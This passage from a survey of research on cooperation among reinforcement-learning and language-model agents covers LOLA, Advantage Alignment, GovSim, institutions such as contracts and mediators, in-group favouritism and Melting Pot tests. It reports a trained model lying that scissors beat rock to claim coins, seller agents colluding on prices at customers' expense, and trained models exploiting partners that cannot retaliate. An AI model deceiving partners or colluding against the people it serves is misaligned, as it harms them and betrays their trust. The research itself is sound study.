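This arrangement protects generous reward networks from exploitation. A selfish reward network cannot free-ride on a generous one because the two never appear in the same game. It can only produce a group of five selfish players, which earns little. Relatedness between reward networks in a game is effectively 1, as it was in groups of cloned robots. Wang and colleagues therefore showed that evolution can find a useful form of concern for others when the program rules out free-riding between reward networks, but not that such concern would persist alongside agents that lack it.

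The evolved rewards differed between the games. In Cleanup, the agents found other agents' earnings rewarding, which is fairly close to a positive *λ*. In Harvest, the networks were more complicated, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents also needed to stop others from taking too many apples. A single value of *λ* might therefore have worked badly in at least one game.

All the agents knew exactly what the others earned. Wang and colleagues proposed adding noise and deception later. Deception seems the more serious of the two, since robots competing for food evolved to hide their light.

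### Learning that takes account of a partner's learning

Agents can also learn to cooperate while caring only about their own points, if their training takes into account that their partners are learning too. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method of this kind, known as LOLA. Let *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the total discounted rewards they can expect. An ordinary learner changes *θ*₁ to raise *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂), with *θ*₂ held fixed. A LOLA learner raises

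*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂),

where Δ*θ*₂ is the step that the partner is about to take to raise *V*₂. That step depends on *θ*₁, because what a partner learns depends on how the agent treats it. The agent can therefore move towards behaviour that makes cooperation the most rewarding thing for its partner to learn.

Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation scores −1 a round and mutual defection scores −2. Two ordinary learners averaged −1.98. Two LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and most of them had learned tit-for-tat. When a LOLA learner played an ordinary one, the LOLA learner averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54, so both did better than two ordinary learners, but the LOLA learner gained more.

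LOLA worked best when an agent could read its partner's parameters directly. In one game, agents collected coloured coins, and an agent lost 2 points whenever its partner took a coin of the agent's colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read their partner's parameters, and about 60% when they had to infer them from the partner's behaviour. An agent that ignored colour would take its own 50% of the time.

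LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022), by Timon Willi and colleagues, calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent acts as though it can shape the other without being shaped in return. Piche and colleagues point out that the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

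Duque and colleagues' method, Advantage Alignment, needs much less calculation. It assumes that every agent is learning to raise its own reward and is more likely to choose actions it expects to bring more reward. An agent can therefore influence its partner by changing how much reward the partner's actions bring. If recent rounds have gone well for the agent, it should now do something that benefits its partner. This makes the partner's recent actions more rewarding, so the partner is more likely to repeat them.

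In place of the ordinary advantage *A*₁, training uses the modified advantage

*M* = *A*₁ + *βγPA*₂.

Here *A*₂ is the partner's advantage in the current round, and *β* is the weight on the extra term. *P* summarizes how earlier rounds went for the agent. It is *γ* times the agent's advantage in the previous round, plus *γ*² times its advantage in the round before that, and so on.

Take the two untrained agents from the start of this section, which each help half the time and so expect 2 points a round. Let *β* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.9, and ignore everything except the last round and this one. If the agent helps now, it does 0.5 points worse than its average and its partner does 2.5 points better. Whether training reinforces this depends on what happened last time:

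- If both agents helped, the agent got 4 points, 2 more than expected. *P* is 1.8, and *M* is −0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.8 × 2.5, or about 1.5. Helping becomes more likely.
- If only the agent helped, it lost a point, which is 3 less than expected. *P* is −2.7 and *M* is about −3.5. Helping becomes less likely.

Over many games, this formula produces something close to tit-for-tat, and Duque and colleagues found that their agents did learn such a policy. The agents learn reciprocity because the formula counts the partner's gains only as a means of influencing the partner, and after a bad round it reinforces actions that harm the partner.

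Duque and colleagues also proved that the extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, which they present as a guarantee of stability. But permanent defection is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the method does nothing to move agents away from it once they reach it.

With more than two players, *A*₂ becomes the sum of everyone else's advantages. The formula then doesn't distinguish players who helped the agent from players who didn't, which is the weakness Boyd and Richerson identified in group reciprocity.

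Duque and colleagues tested groups of seven in a game much like Harvest, taken from a collection of test worlds called Melting Pot. With *β* = 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate apples as fast as they could. With *β* = 1, each agent guarded a bush and zapped anyone who came near. With *β* = 2, most runs produced agents that moved around the map and left some apples on every bush. These agents benefited the group most, but greedy agents exploited them. The territorial agents scored best when the group included two exploiters. These results come from the best of ten training runs, so they are weak evidence of how reliably the method works in groups.

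### Language models trained against each other

Sandholm and Crites's agents began with no habits, whereas language models have already learned from large amounts of human writing and from further training in good behaviour, so they might be less likely to learn to defect. Piche and colleagues tested this with small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds.

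The first game was a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. The prompts did not name the game, and they labelled the moves A and B so that the models could not just repeat well-known advice.

In the second game, players divided hats, books and balls, and could see how much each item was worth to both players. The third game, Trust-and-Split, added conversation. Each player privately received rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand valued each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other valued each at 1. Each player sent one message, and then both said how many coins they wanted. If they asked for more than ten in total, they got shares in proportion to their requests.

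If both players are honest and leave all ten coins to whoever values them more, that player gets 100 points and the other gets 0. Each player is equally likely to have the winning hand, so each averages 50 points. If both always ask for all ten coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5.

Ordinary multi-agent training made every model greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models cooperated enough at first to start above the greedy score, but they drifted down to it under a reward that favoured defection. In the other two games, the Qwen models improved briefly before becoming greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and became greedy without improving first. In Trust-and-Split, the models reported their hands truthfully to each other but still requested all the coins.

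A selfishly trained model could also exploit a larger one that was no longer learning. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to outscore it. The Qwen model sometimes insisted that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. The low reasoning effort probably mattered, since GPT-OSS-120B used its limited reasoning for arithmetic instead of considering whether its partner was lying.

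Advantage Alignment did much better. Piche and colleagues used it to train one of the Qwen models eight times, then paired the resulting models with different partners. The table gives average points per round, with the trained model's score first.

| Partner | Dividing items | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Another model trained the same way | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| A partner that always cooperates | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
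| A greedy partner | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| For comparison, two greedy players | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

The trained models cooperated with each other and lost very little to greedy partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, they lost only the opening round to a partner that always defected. Piche and colleagues then trained a new, selfish model against a frozen one that had learned by Advantage Alignment. This is a much harder test than playing a fixed opponent, because the new model could search for weaknesses. It found none worth exploiting and learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned it the most.

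As the middle row of the table shows, a partner that always cooperated did worse when dividing items with these models than the models did with each other, and the models kept the difference. They cooperated with partners that would retaliate and exploited those that wouldn't, much as win-stay lose-shift does. This counts against ozb's hope that agents will learn to respect the less intelligent, at least where the weaker party cannot retaliate.

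The method also has practical limits:

- Two of the eight runs ended in greed in each of the two division games.
- It worked only on Qwen models. With a model called Olmo 3, all three attempts broke down into malformed text.
- During training, the program needs to know the partner's rewards, though the finished model does not.
- If *β* is too large, agents can raise *M* by doing badly themselves, because two negative advantages multiply to a positive number.

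Every game had only two players, so retaliation could never harm a bystander. Piche and colleagues' results therefore do not show whether language models trained this way would cooperate in groups.

### Cooperation learned from varied partners

Advantage Alignment builds assumptions about the partner into its training rule. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that two self-interested agents can learn to cooperate without such assumptions, provided they meet enough different partners. Their agents were small neural networks that could take the whole match so far into account. They played a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds in which an agent could give up 1 point to give its partner 2.

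Each learning agent played half its matches against another learner. In the other half, it faced a fixed strategy with five randomly set probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Nobody told the agent which kind of partner it had. Agents trained on this mixture came to cooperate with each other, whether they used a standard learning algorithm or one that Weis and colleagues designed.

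The researchers then removed parts of the set-up to see which ones cooperation depended on. Learners that trained only against each other ended up defecting. So did learners that had varied partners but were told each partner's identity at the start of the match. To cooperate, the agents needed varied partners and also had to work out from a partner's behaviour whom they were dealing with.

Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion, and they tested each step separately:

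1. An agent trained against random fixed strategies learned to identify its partner during a match and to switch to whatever scored best against it.
2. This adaptability made it exploitable. A new agent trained against a frozen copy learned to play in a way that made cooperation the copy's best response, and then took an unfair share of the points.
3. Two of these extortioners, trained against each other, pushed each other towards cooperation within each match. Further training then strengthened the change.

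Extortion played a similar role in the evolving populations that Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund studied, where it helped cooperation get started but did not last. The third step was less reliable with the standard algorithm, whose agents moved towards cooperation at first but in some runs later fell back into mutual defection.

This may also explain why Piche and colleagues' models became greedy under ordinary training, in which each model played only against its current self. Adding older versions of the same model as partners helped only when Advantage Alignment was also used. Older versions of one model are probably much more alike than strategies drawn at random, so the more varied mixture would be worth trying on language models. Weis and colleagues did not test it on them, and they used only one game.

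These agents also learned reciprocity. Partway through training, they defected heavily against fixed strategies that didn't resemble tit-for-tat. An agent that has learned the best response to every partner will exploit a partner that always helps.

### Reputation among 500 learners

Reciprocity between two players doesn't help when agents rarely meet the same partner twice. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) tested reputation in a population of 500 learning agents that met at random for single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent was rewarded only for its own points and could see whether its own reputation and its partner's were good or bad. After each round, the program judged every agent by a fixed rule.

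Two rules, Stern Judging and Simple Standing, led to cooperation. Under Stern Judging, an agent gets a good reputation by helping partners with a good reputation and refusing those with a bad one, and a bad reputation for anything else. Simple Standing is more lenient, and an agent gets a bad reputation only by refusing a partner with a good one. Under the other rules, the population ended up defecting. One of these rated every helper good and every refuser bad, so refusing to help a defector damaged an agent's reputation. Nowak's model of indirect reciprocity avoids this problem by assumption.

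Even under the two successful rules, cooperation spread only once enough agents helped selectively. Stern Judging needed fewer of them. Agents reached this threshold more readily with some learning algorithms than with others, so the same rule could succeed or fail depending on the algorithm.

These agents cooperated in a much larger group than any other in this section, without any built-in concern for others. But the program assigned every reputation centrally and showed it to everyone. In Nowak's terms, *q* stays at 1 however large the population grows, whereas agents that relied on gossip would know less about their partners as it grew. Chiva Gil plans to replace the central system with agents that pass on information themselves, possibly dishonestly.

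## Simulated societies of language-model agents

Unlike Chiva Gil's 500 learners, language models start with habits from earlier training. If agents built on them cooperate, they may have learned to do so before the simulation began.

Most of these societies do not train the models, so anything an agent learns in the simulation has to come from the text it reads. In each round, a program sends every agent a text prompt containing the rules, the agent's instructions and some history, and the agent replies with a move. The prompt changes either because the history grows or because the program copies the instructions of successful agents.

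The points at stake are also only numbers in the text. An agent that gives up a point for its partner is worse off in the game, but no later training makes it less likely to give again. Giving therefore harms the agent less than it harmed the digital organisms in Avida, which ran more slowly after giving energy away.

### Early societies and a missing control

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulated society in which five agents share a resource, such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If each agent catches 10 tons from a full lake, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each catches 15, the 25 that remain double to 50, and the same catches the next month empty the lake.

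GPT-4o did best of the 15 models, but it sustained the resource for 12 months in only 53.3% of runs. That fell to 33.3% when a greedy newcomer joined. Piatti and colleagues found that many models could not work out the long-term effects of their catches, and that agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Selfishness was therefore probably not the main reason for the failures.

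*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) added selection. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds, never meeting the same partner twice. In each pair, one agent could give up some of its units, and the other received twice that amount. The richest six survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents reached the highest scores, followed by those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Results also varied considerably between runs of the same model.

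Generosity may grow in such a society because selection favors generous agents, or because the model tends to make strategies more generous whenever it writes new ones, regardless of which agents survive. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate these explanations. In the study, populations of 20 agents solved arithmetic problems. Each round, the program replaced some agents with new ones, and a language model wrote the new agents' instructions by revising those of existing agents.

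| Condition | Who left | Whose instructions the program copied | Accuracy, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | Bankrupt agents | The most profitable agents' | 37% to 94% |
| Charges for the length of answers | Bankrupt agents | The most profitable agents' | 37% to 10% |
| No selection | Random agents | Random agents' | 38% to 67% |

The rise without selection was not statistically significant in ten runs, but it was large enough to be a concern. Without that third condition, a researcher might have credited selection with the whole improvement under fines. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the donor game had no such control, so it remains unclear how much of Claude's improvement came from selection.

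Penalising length made accuracy collapse as a side effect, because short answers were usually worse. If agents need lengthy reasoning to notice what others need, selecting for cheap or fast agents could reduce helping in the same way.

Researchers can also try to stop agents from recognising the game. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, warn that if a game displays its rewards, a model may retrieve a strategy from its training text instead of working one out. Their fishing agents had to infer the effects of their actions from experience. Agents could punish one another, see how well others were doing and vote on a shared norm. Some agents started with altruistic instructions, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and others started with selfish ones.

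Where fish grew back quickly, the choice of model accounted for about 28% of the variation in how long societies survived, and the initial mix of altruistic and selfish agents for about 2%. Societies of smaller models often lasted longer with selfish instructions, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved. Gupta and colleagues also found that seeing others' success could be harmful, since agents may copy whoever is winning in the short term. Societies that started selfish lasted 38 rounds on average when they could vote on norms but not learn from their peers, compared with an overall average of about 21.

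Hiding the rewards reduces the problem of prior habits but does not remove it. A model trained on text about overfishing will probably recognise the dilemma of a shared lake even without a payoff table.

### Contributions that ignore the stakes

A habit is easiest to recognize when it has no benefit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with a known probability.

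If every player pays an equal share of the target, each gives up 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody pays and the risk is 10%, each player can expect to keep 36, so the group does better by paying nothing. At a risk of 90%, players who pay nothing can expect to keep only 4, so the equal share is much better. The two options break even at a risk of 50%.

Four of the five models contributed about the equal share at every risk above zero. Four also contributed at zero risk, though not the same four. The table gives the average number of units each agent contributed at zero risk when all six players used the same model.

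| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, only own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

These payments benefit nobody, so they are not altruistic. Removing words like "disaster" from the prompt made little difference, but telling each agent that only its own payoff mattered stopped most of the payments. Even then, GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model that went from paying little at low risk to paying the equal share at high risk.

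Lack of understanding does not fully explain this. In separate questions, three of the models mostly identified the more profitable plan and changed their answer as the risk changed, but they kept paying the same amount. Extreme caution could explain paying at a 10% risk, but not paying at zero risk or the payments that Qwen and Grok kept making after the outcome was already certain.

When all the agents in a group are copies of one model, a fixed habit can look like a well-judged strategy. At high risk, Gemini's habit of contributing 2 units a round is exactly right, and all-Gemini groups always reached the target. Qwen's agents usually contributed 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which leaves a group of six with 108 units, 12 short of the target. When one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

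Some models also took advantage of generous partners. GPT-5.6 Luna paid only 10.5 units when it played with five Grok agents, which overpaid. The agents therefore responded to their partners, though they hardly responded to the risk.

### Larger groups and larger populations

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested much larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* by having models write strategies in advance. Three inexpensive models described strategies in words and then turned them into code. Half of the prompts asked for a collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half asked for a selfish one. The models produced 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, for a total of 9,216 programs. These programs could play in groups of 4 to 256 without further calls to a model.

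There were three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

- In a public goods game, the program doubles contributions and shares them equally.
- In a collective-risk game, everyone gains 2 points if at least half of the group contributes.
- In a resource game, players can harvest gently or intensively, and heavy use leaves less for later.

Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. When Willis and colleagues mixed collective and selfish strategies from the same model, groups generally did worse as the share of selfish strategies grew. In the resource game, groups of four Gemini strategies did well whatever the mix, but groups of 64 achieved only about half the possible welfare even when every strategy was collective.

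The researchers then simulated selection among 512 users of AI assistants. The program placed users in random groups of 4 or 64, and users tended to adopt the model and attitude of peers who scored better. The table gives the results after about 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total score and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
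|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish strategies dominated in all three games when groups had 64 agents. Collective strategies did somewhat better in smaller groups in the public goods and resource games. This is partly expected from the payoffs in a public goods game, since a contributor gets back less of each unit in a larger group.

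Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection explains the better results in groups of four. If half the users are collective, about one in 16 groups of four contains only collective users, and such groups can do very well. Groups of 64 almost never contain only collective users. But chance grouping cannot be the whole explanation in the public goods game, where a player that always contributes still earns, on average, half a point less per round than one that never does. Reciprocity probably matters more. The average collective strategy resembled a rule of contributing only if at least one other player, or in Gemini's case all three, had just contributed. Boyd and Richerson's analysis predicts that such rules work better in small groups.

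The attitude in the prompt is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. In the resource game with groups of four, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, split almost evenly between collective and selfish prompts, yet the resource stayed healthy. A model asked for a selfish strategy may still preserve the resource because destroying it would be bad for its user.

The simulation had no reputations, punishment or conversation. It also had users copy successful peers, which people in the network experiments mostly did not do. The results give good reason to worry about large anonymous groups, but they do not show that real assistants will become selfish.

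Huynh and colleagues found that size had the opposite effect. They simulated imitation among their five models, using the payoffs from mixed games. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen, which paid the least relative to its partners. In a population of 30 at moderate and high risk, selection favoured Gemini, which paid the equal share.

The two results are compatible because the studies varied different kinds of size. Willis and colleagues changed how many agents played together. Huynh and colleagues kept every game at six players and changed how many agents competed to be copied. Suppose the risk of loss is 90%, five players pay 20 units each and the sixth pays 18. The pool is 2 units short, so the five can expect to keep 2 units each and the sixth 2.2. If those six are the whole population, the agent that underpaid is the most successful one to copy.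 In a larger population, agents in groups that met the target keep 20 units each, far more than anyone in the failed group can expect.

The winning model switched from Qwen to Gemini at only seven or eight agents. This switch depended on fairly strong selection and on which models were available, and at low risk Qwen won in both populations. The general pattern agrees with the experiments on iron-collecting bacteria, where helpers gained less when they competed mainly with those they had helped. A designer who wants to scale up a cooperative society should therefore add small groups before enlarging any group.

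### Contracts, mediators and changing partners

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, looked for rules that would make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents. They instructed six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Without such rules, the five newer models almost always defected, while GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated. The instruction to maximise their own points probably explains much of the contrast with the contributors in Huynh's experiment. Most of those contributors also stopped giving at zero risk when only their own payoff mattered.

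Tewolde and colleagues then tried four remedies. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

- Under repetition, the same agents keep playing, with an 80% chance of another round each time. Each can see the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, agents change partners every round and can see a new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they can also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
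- Under mediation, agents can let a trusted program choose for them. A useful mediator cooperates if both agents delegate and defects if only one does. Delegating is then never worse than defecting.
- Under contracts, agents agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector has to pay its partner 2 points, it ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does.

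The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In the table, 0 means the payoff when everyone defects and 1 means the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happened after simulated selection made the more successful models common.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
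| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection worsened outcomes when there was no remedy and greatly improved them when there was one. This is encouraging for designers because it means the remedies did not depend on agents being naive. However, selection could only change how common each of the six models was, so it could not produce a new strategy for getting around a contract.

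Changing partners reduced cooperation the most. The agents did not reward good records, although in theory a full enough record allows cooperation among strangers. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. Timing may explain part of this, since partners lack a record only at the start. More information made the result slightly worse. Chiva Gil's learners did better when a central program reduced every history to "good" or "bad", so agents may need a simple shared judgement more than additional history.

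Contracts and mediation worked best, but they also gave the agents the most outside help, since the program enforced every payment and the mediator always acted as promised. The agents mostly cited their own points and strategic advantage as reasons for their choices, and the newer models defected when no remedy was in place. Tewolde and colleagues therefore provide strong evidence that institutions can produce cooperation without altruism. Agents that depend on such institutions would also need them outside the simulation.

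### Agents that give something up

In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) studied agents that could make others better off by moving house. They placed 225 agents in nine blocks, each with room for 50. An agent's satisfaction peaks at 1 when its block is half full and falls faster below that point than above it.

An agent in a block of 30 has a satisfaction of 0.9. If it moves to a block of 20, its satisfaction drops to 0.84, but the 29 agents it leaves behind gain 0.02 each and its 20 new neighbours gain 0.04 each. The move is altruistic, and the others gain 1.38 in total, 23 times what the agent loses.

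Models differed sharply in how often they made moves that raised total satisfaction without any gain to the mover. These were about 54% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves and 52% of DeepSeek-R1's, but only 0.3% of o1-mini's and none of o3-mini's. Societies of Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-R1 agents reached the best possible arrangement. Adding a public message board, where agents could post and like appeals, raised the share of such moves to 2.7% for o1-mini and from zero to 22.7% for a small Qwen model.

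Li and colleagues call the generous tendency inherent, but they prompted agents to consider both their own satisfaction and everyone's. The models that moved for the common good may have given everyone's satisfaction more weight. The counts may also be small, since Gemini's percentages without the message board are all multiples of one-thirteenth and could come from as few as 13 moves. The comparison still shows that models respond to the same prompt very differently, but it doesn't show that altruism emerged from life in the society.

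In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents share a fishery like GovSim's, but they can also remove one another. Each agent needs 7 units a round to survive. Agents can propose laws as short computer programs, which take effect if a majority votes for them. A test run before the vote shows what each law would do.

When fish were plentiful, lawmaking raised the share of communities that survived without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 units a round. Five agents need 35 units and four need 28, so removing one member early enough could save the rest. Only 2.5% of communities in this version survived without anyone starving.

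The agents did consider removing members. Across all versions, about 17% of the 2,171 proposals were laws whose test run showed which members would be removed, but only 1.6% of these passed. Many would have removed more members than the arithmetic required. In the harshest version, 91 of 118 such laws would have removed at least two members, and only one of those 91 passed. It removed four members, including its author, and three of the four voted for it.

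Rehm then had agents vote repeatedly on the same law, which removed a named member, with different sentences added to the prompt. When food was scarcest and the prompt had no added sentence, 34% of votes accepted the voter's own removal. A sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and one about self-interest cut it to 2.5%. The agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves therefore depended heavily on the prompt. A society that looks altruistic under one prompt may have learned very little altruism that would remain under a different one.

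Procedural requirements reduced support for removing another agent more than the prospect of harm did. Support fell by 28 percentage points when the prompt required evidence and a prior warning, but by only 10 when it stated that the removed agent would die. In a test with a different law, 8% of votes supported removal if the test run identified the victim at once, and 55% if the removal would happen later and the ballot did not identify anyone. Most voters who approved the delayed version understood that it involved removal, since about two-thirds of all voters' explanations mentioned it.

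In the harshest version, extended reasoning and a treasury of 100 units to share out each raised the rate of survival without starvation to 27.5%. All 11 communities that succeeded with extended reasoning removed members, while 10 of the 11 that succeeded with a treasury kept all five. A designer can therefore sometimes do more good by removing the need for sacrifice than by making agents more willing to sacrifice.

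### Favouritism learned from the group

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested whether 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models limit their altruism to their own group. Chen assigned eight agents to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided 10 points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then tested the agents on single decisions, with and without the group names and the history of those rounds.

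When agents had to give all the points away, group names alone often produced strong favouritism. Among the 12 OpenAI models with a large effect, the typical agent gave its own group about 6 points more than the other group. When agents could keep points for themselves, that gap shrank to about 2. Earlier studies did not let agents keep points, so they probably overstated the effect of names.

The history mattered more once giving had a cost. On 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, it added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism, which also extended to strangers with the same group name. To find out why, Chen replaced the real history with invented ones:

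- If each group had favoured itself, agents favoured their own group.
- If everyone had split the points evenly, favouritism nearly disappeared.
- If the agent's own group had favoured the other group, agents favoured the other group too.

The third result appeared in all 18 models. Chen concludes that the favouritism is mostly conformity, with agents copying what they have seen their group do and using the name to decide which strangers to include. The stronger OpenAI models gave more to a generous outsider than to a stingy member of their own group. Different wordings changed the size of the effect, and one removed it in several smaller models, so the exact figures are less reliable than the pattern.

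In Hammond and Axelrod's grid model, favouritism spread because it helped groups compete for space. Chen's agents did not compete to survive or reproduce, and watching others was enough for favouritism to spread. A society that starts fair might therefore stay fair. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies in live societies, so its agents saw only fairness. But after reading an invented history of favouritism, it gave its own group 5.6 points more. Its fairness would be fragile in a society where others already favoured their own groups.

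Claude Opus 5.5 was less easily led towards favouritism. It gave its own group only 0.8 points more after the same kind of history, but gave the other group 3.2 points more after seeing its own group favour the other group. This suggests that a model's earlier training can make it copy generosity more readily than favouritism.

Agents can also cooperate at the expense of people outside their group. In the pricing experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents, each aiming to maximise its own profit, sold goods that cost each of them 10 to buy. They faced a social dilemma, because each could win customers by charging slightly less than the others, but all would lose profit if prices fell to 10.

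With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listing. Matching is weaker evidence of collusion, since a price war would also leave everyone charging the same price, close to 10. A score based only on the sellers' earnings would have rated this as successful cooperation, although the sellers solved their dilemma at their customers' expense.

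Anthropic attributes part of the problem to the tendency of agents built on the same model to make the same choices. In one project, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. Like the cloned robots that shared so readily, copies of one model are likely to meet partners that behave as they do. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulation, the surviving tit-for-tat players started cooperation again, but if all copies of a model defect together, none may be left to do so.

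## Tests with unfamiliar partners and settings

An agent's success with copies of itself is weak evidence of how well it will do with strangers. Suppose the agents in one group all learn to pass oncoming agents on the left, and those in another group all learn to pass on the right. Each group gets a perfect score because its members never collide with each other, but a member of one group will collide with a member of the other every time they meet in a corridor.

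Helping has a similar problem. Two agents that always help score the same as two tit-for-tat players, so we can't tell the strategies apart from their scores, however long the agents play. Pairing each agent with a partner that never helps makes the scores differ, because that partner can exploit the unconditional helper in every round but the tit-for-tat player only in the first.

Researchers use held-out tests to find such differences, usually without letting the agents learn any further during the test.

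### Melting Pot and its contest

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built more than 80 such tests, set in 21 game worlds for 2 to 16 players. Designers can train their agents in a world for as long as they like, but the agents meet their test partners only in the test. The map and the rules stay the same, so only the partners are new. There are three kinds of test:

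- In resident tests, the trained agents are the majority and a few strangers join them. These tests show whether the agents' cooperation withstands outsiders.
- In visitor tests, the trained agents are the minority and may have to fit in with the strangers' customs.
- In universalisation tests, copies of a single trained agent fill every place. These tests catch agents that rely on others to do a particular job. In the river-cleaning game Cleanup, a group can do well if some members always clean and the rest always eat, but a group of eaters would soon have no apples.

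*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 250 tests. In one visitor test, four visitors and 12 residents plant and eat berries of three colours, and berries ripen faster when more of the field has their colour. The visitors get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, but the residents tend to plant green. A visitor that eats whatever is ripe gets 1 point a berry in an all-green field, compared with an average of 1.33 in an even mixture. But berries ripen three times as fast in the all-green field, so the visitor can earn more than twice as much by going along with the residents' choice.

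The strangers are also trained agents. The researchers first train simple behaviours, such as cleaning, and then write a short script that switches between them. One stranger in Cleanup, for example, is a conditional cooperator that cleans only when others do.

For altruism, the most useful comparison is between agents trained on their own rewards and agents trained on a shared reward. In Leibo and colleagues' tests, the shared-reward agents did worse overall. One game was a stag hunt, in which hunting together brings the highest reward but hunting a stag alone is risky. With two of the three learning algorithms, shared-reward agents did about as well as selfish ones in training, but their scores with strangers were closer to those of an agent acting at random. They had learned only how to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In Cleanup, however, only shared-reward agents did significantly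 better than random.

These scores do not measure how the strangers fared. Leibo and colleagues measured that separately, in tests where strangers were not outnumbered, and found that strangers usually earned more alongside shared-reward agents. The help therefore extended beyond the agents' training partners. This does not show that the agents would help someone they recognised as an outsider, because they may not have distinguished strangers from their training partners.

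In the 2022 version, shared-reward agents were now among the best in the stag hunt, and the learning algorithm that had previously ranked last did best. Agapiou and colleagues still found that shared-reward agents did worse overall but better in some social dilemmas, so that pattern is better supported than the result for any one game.

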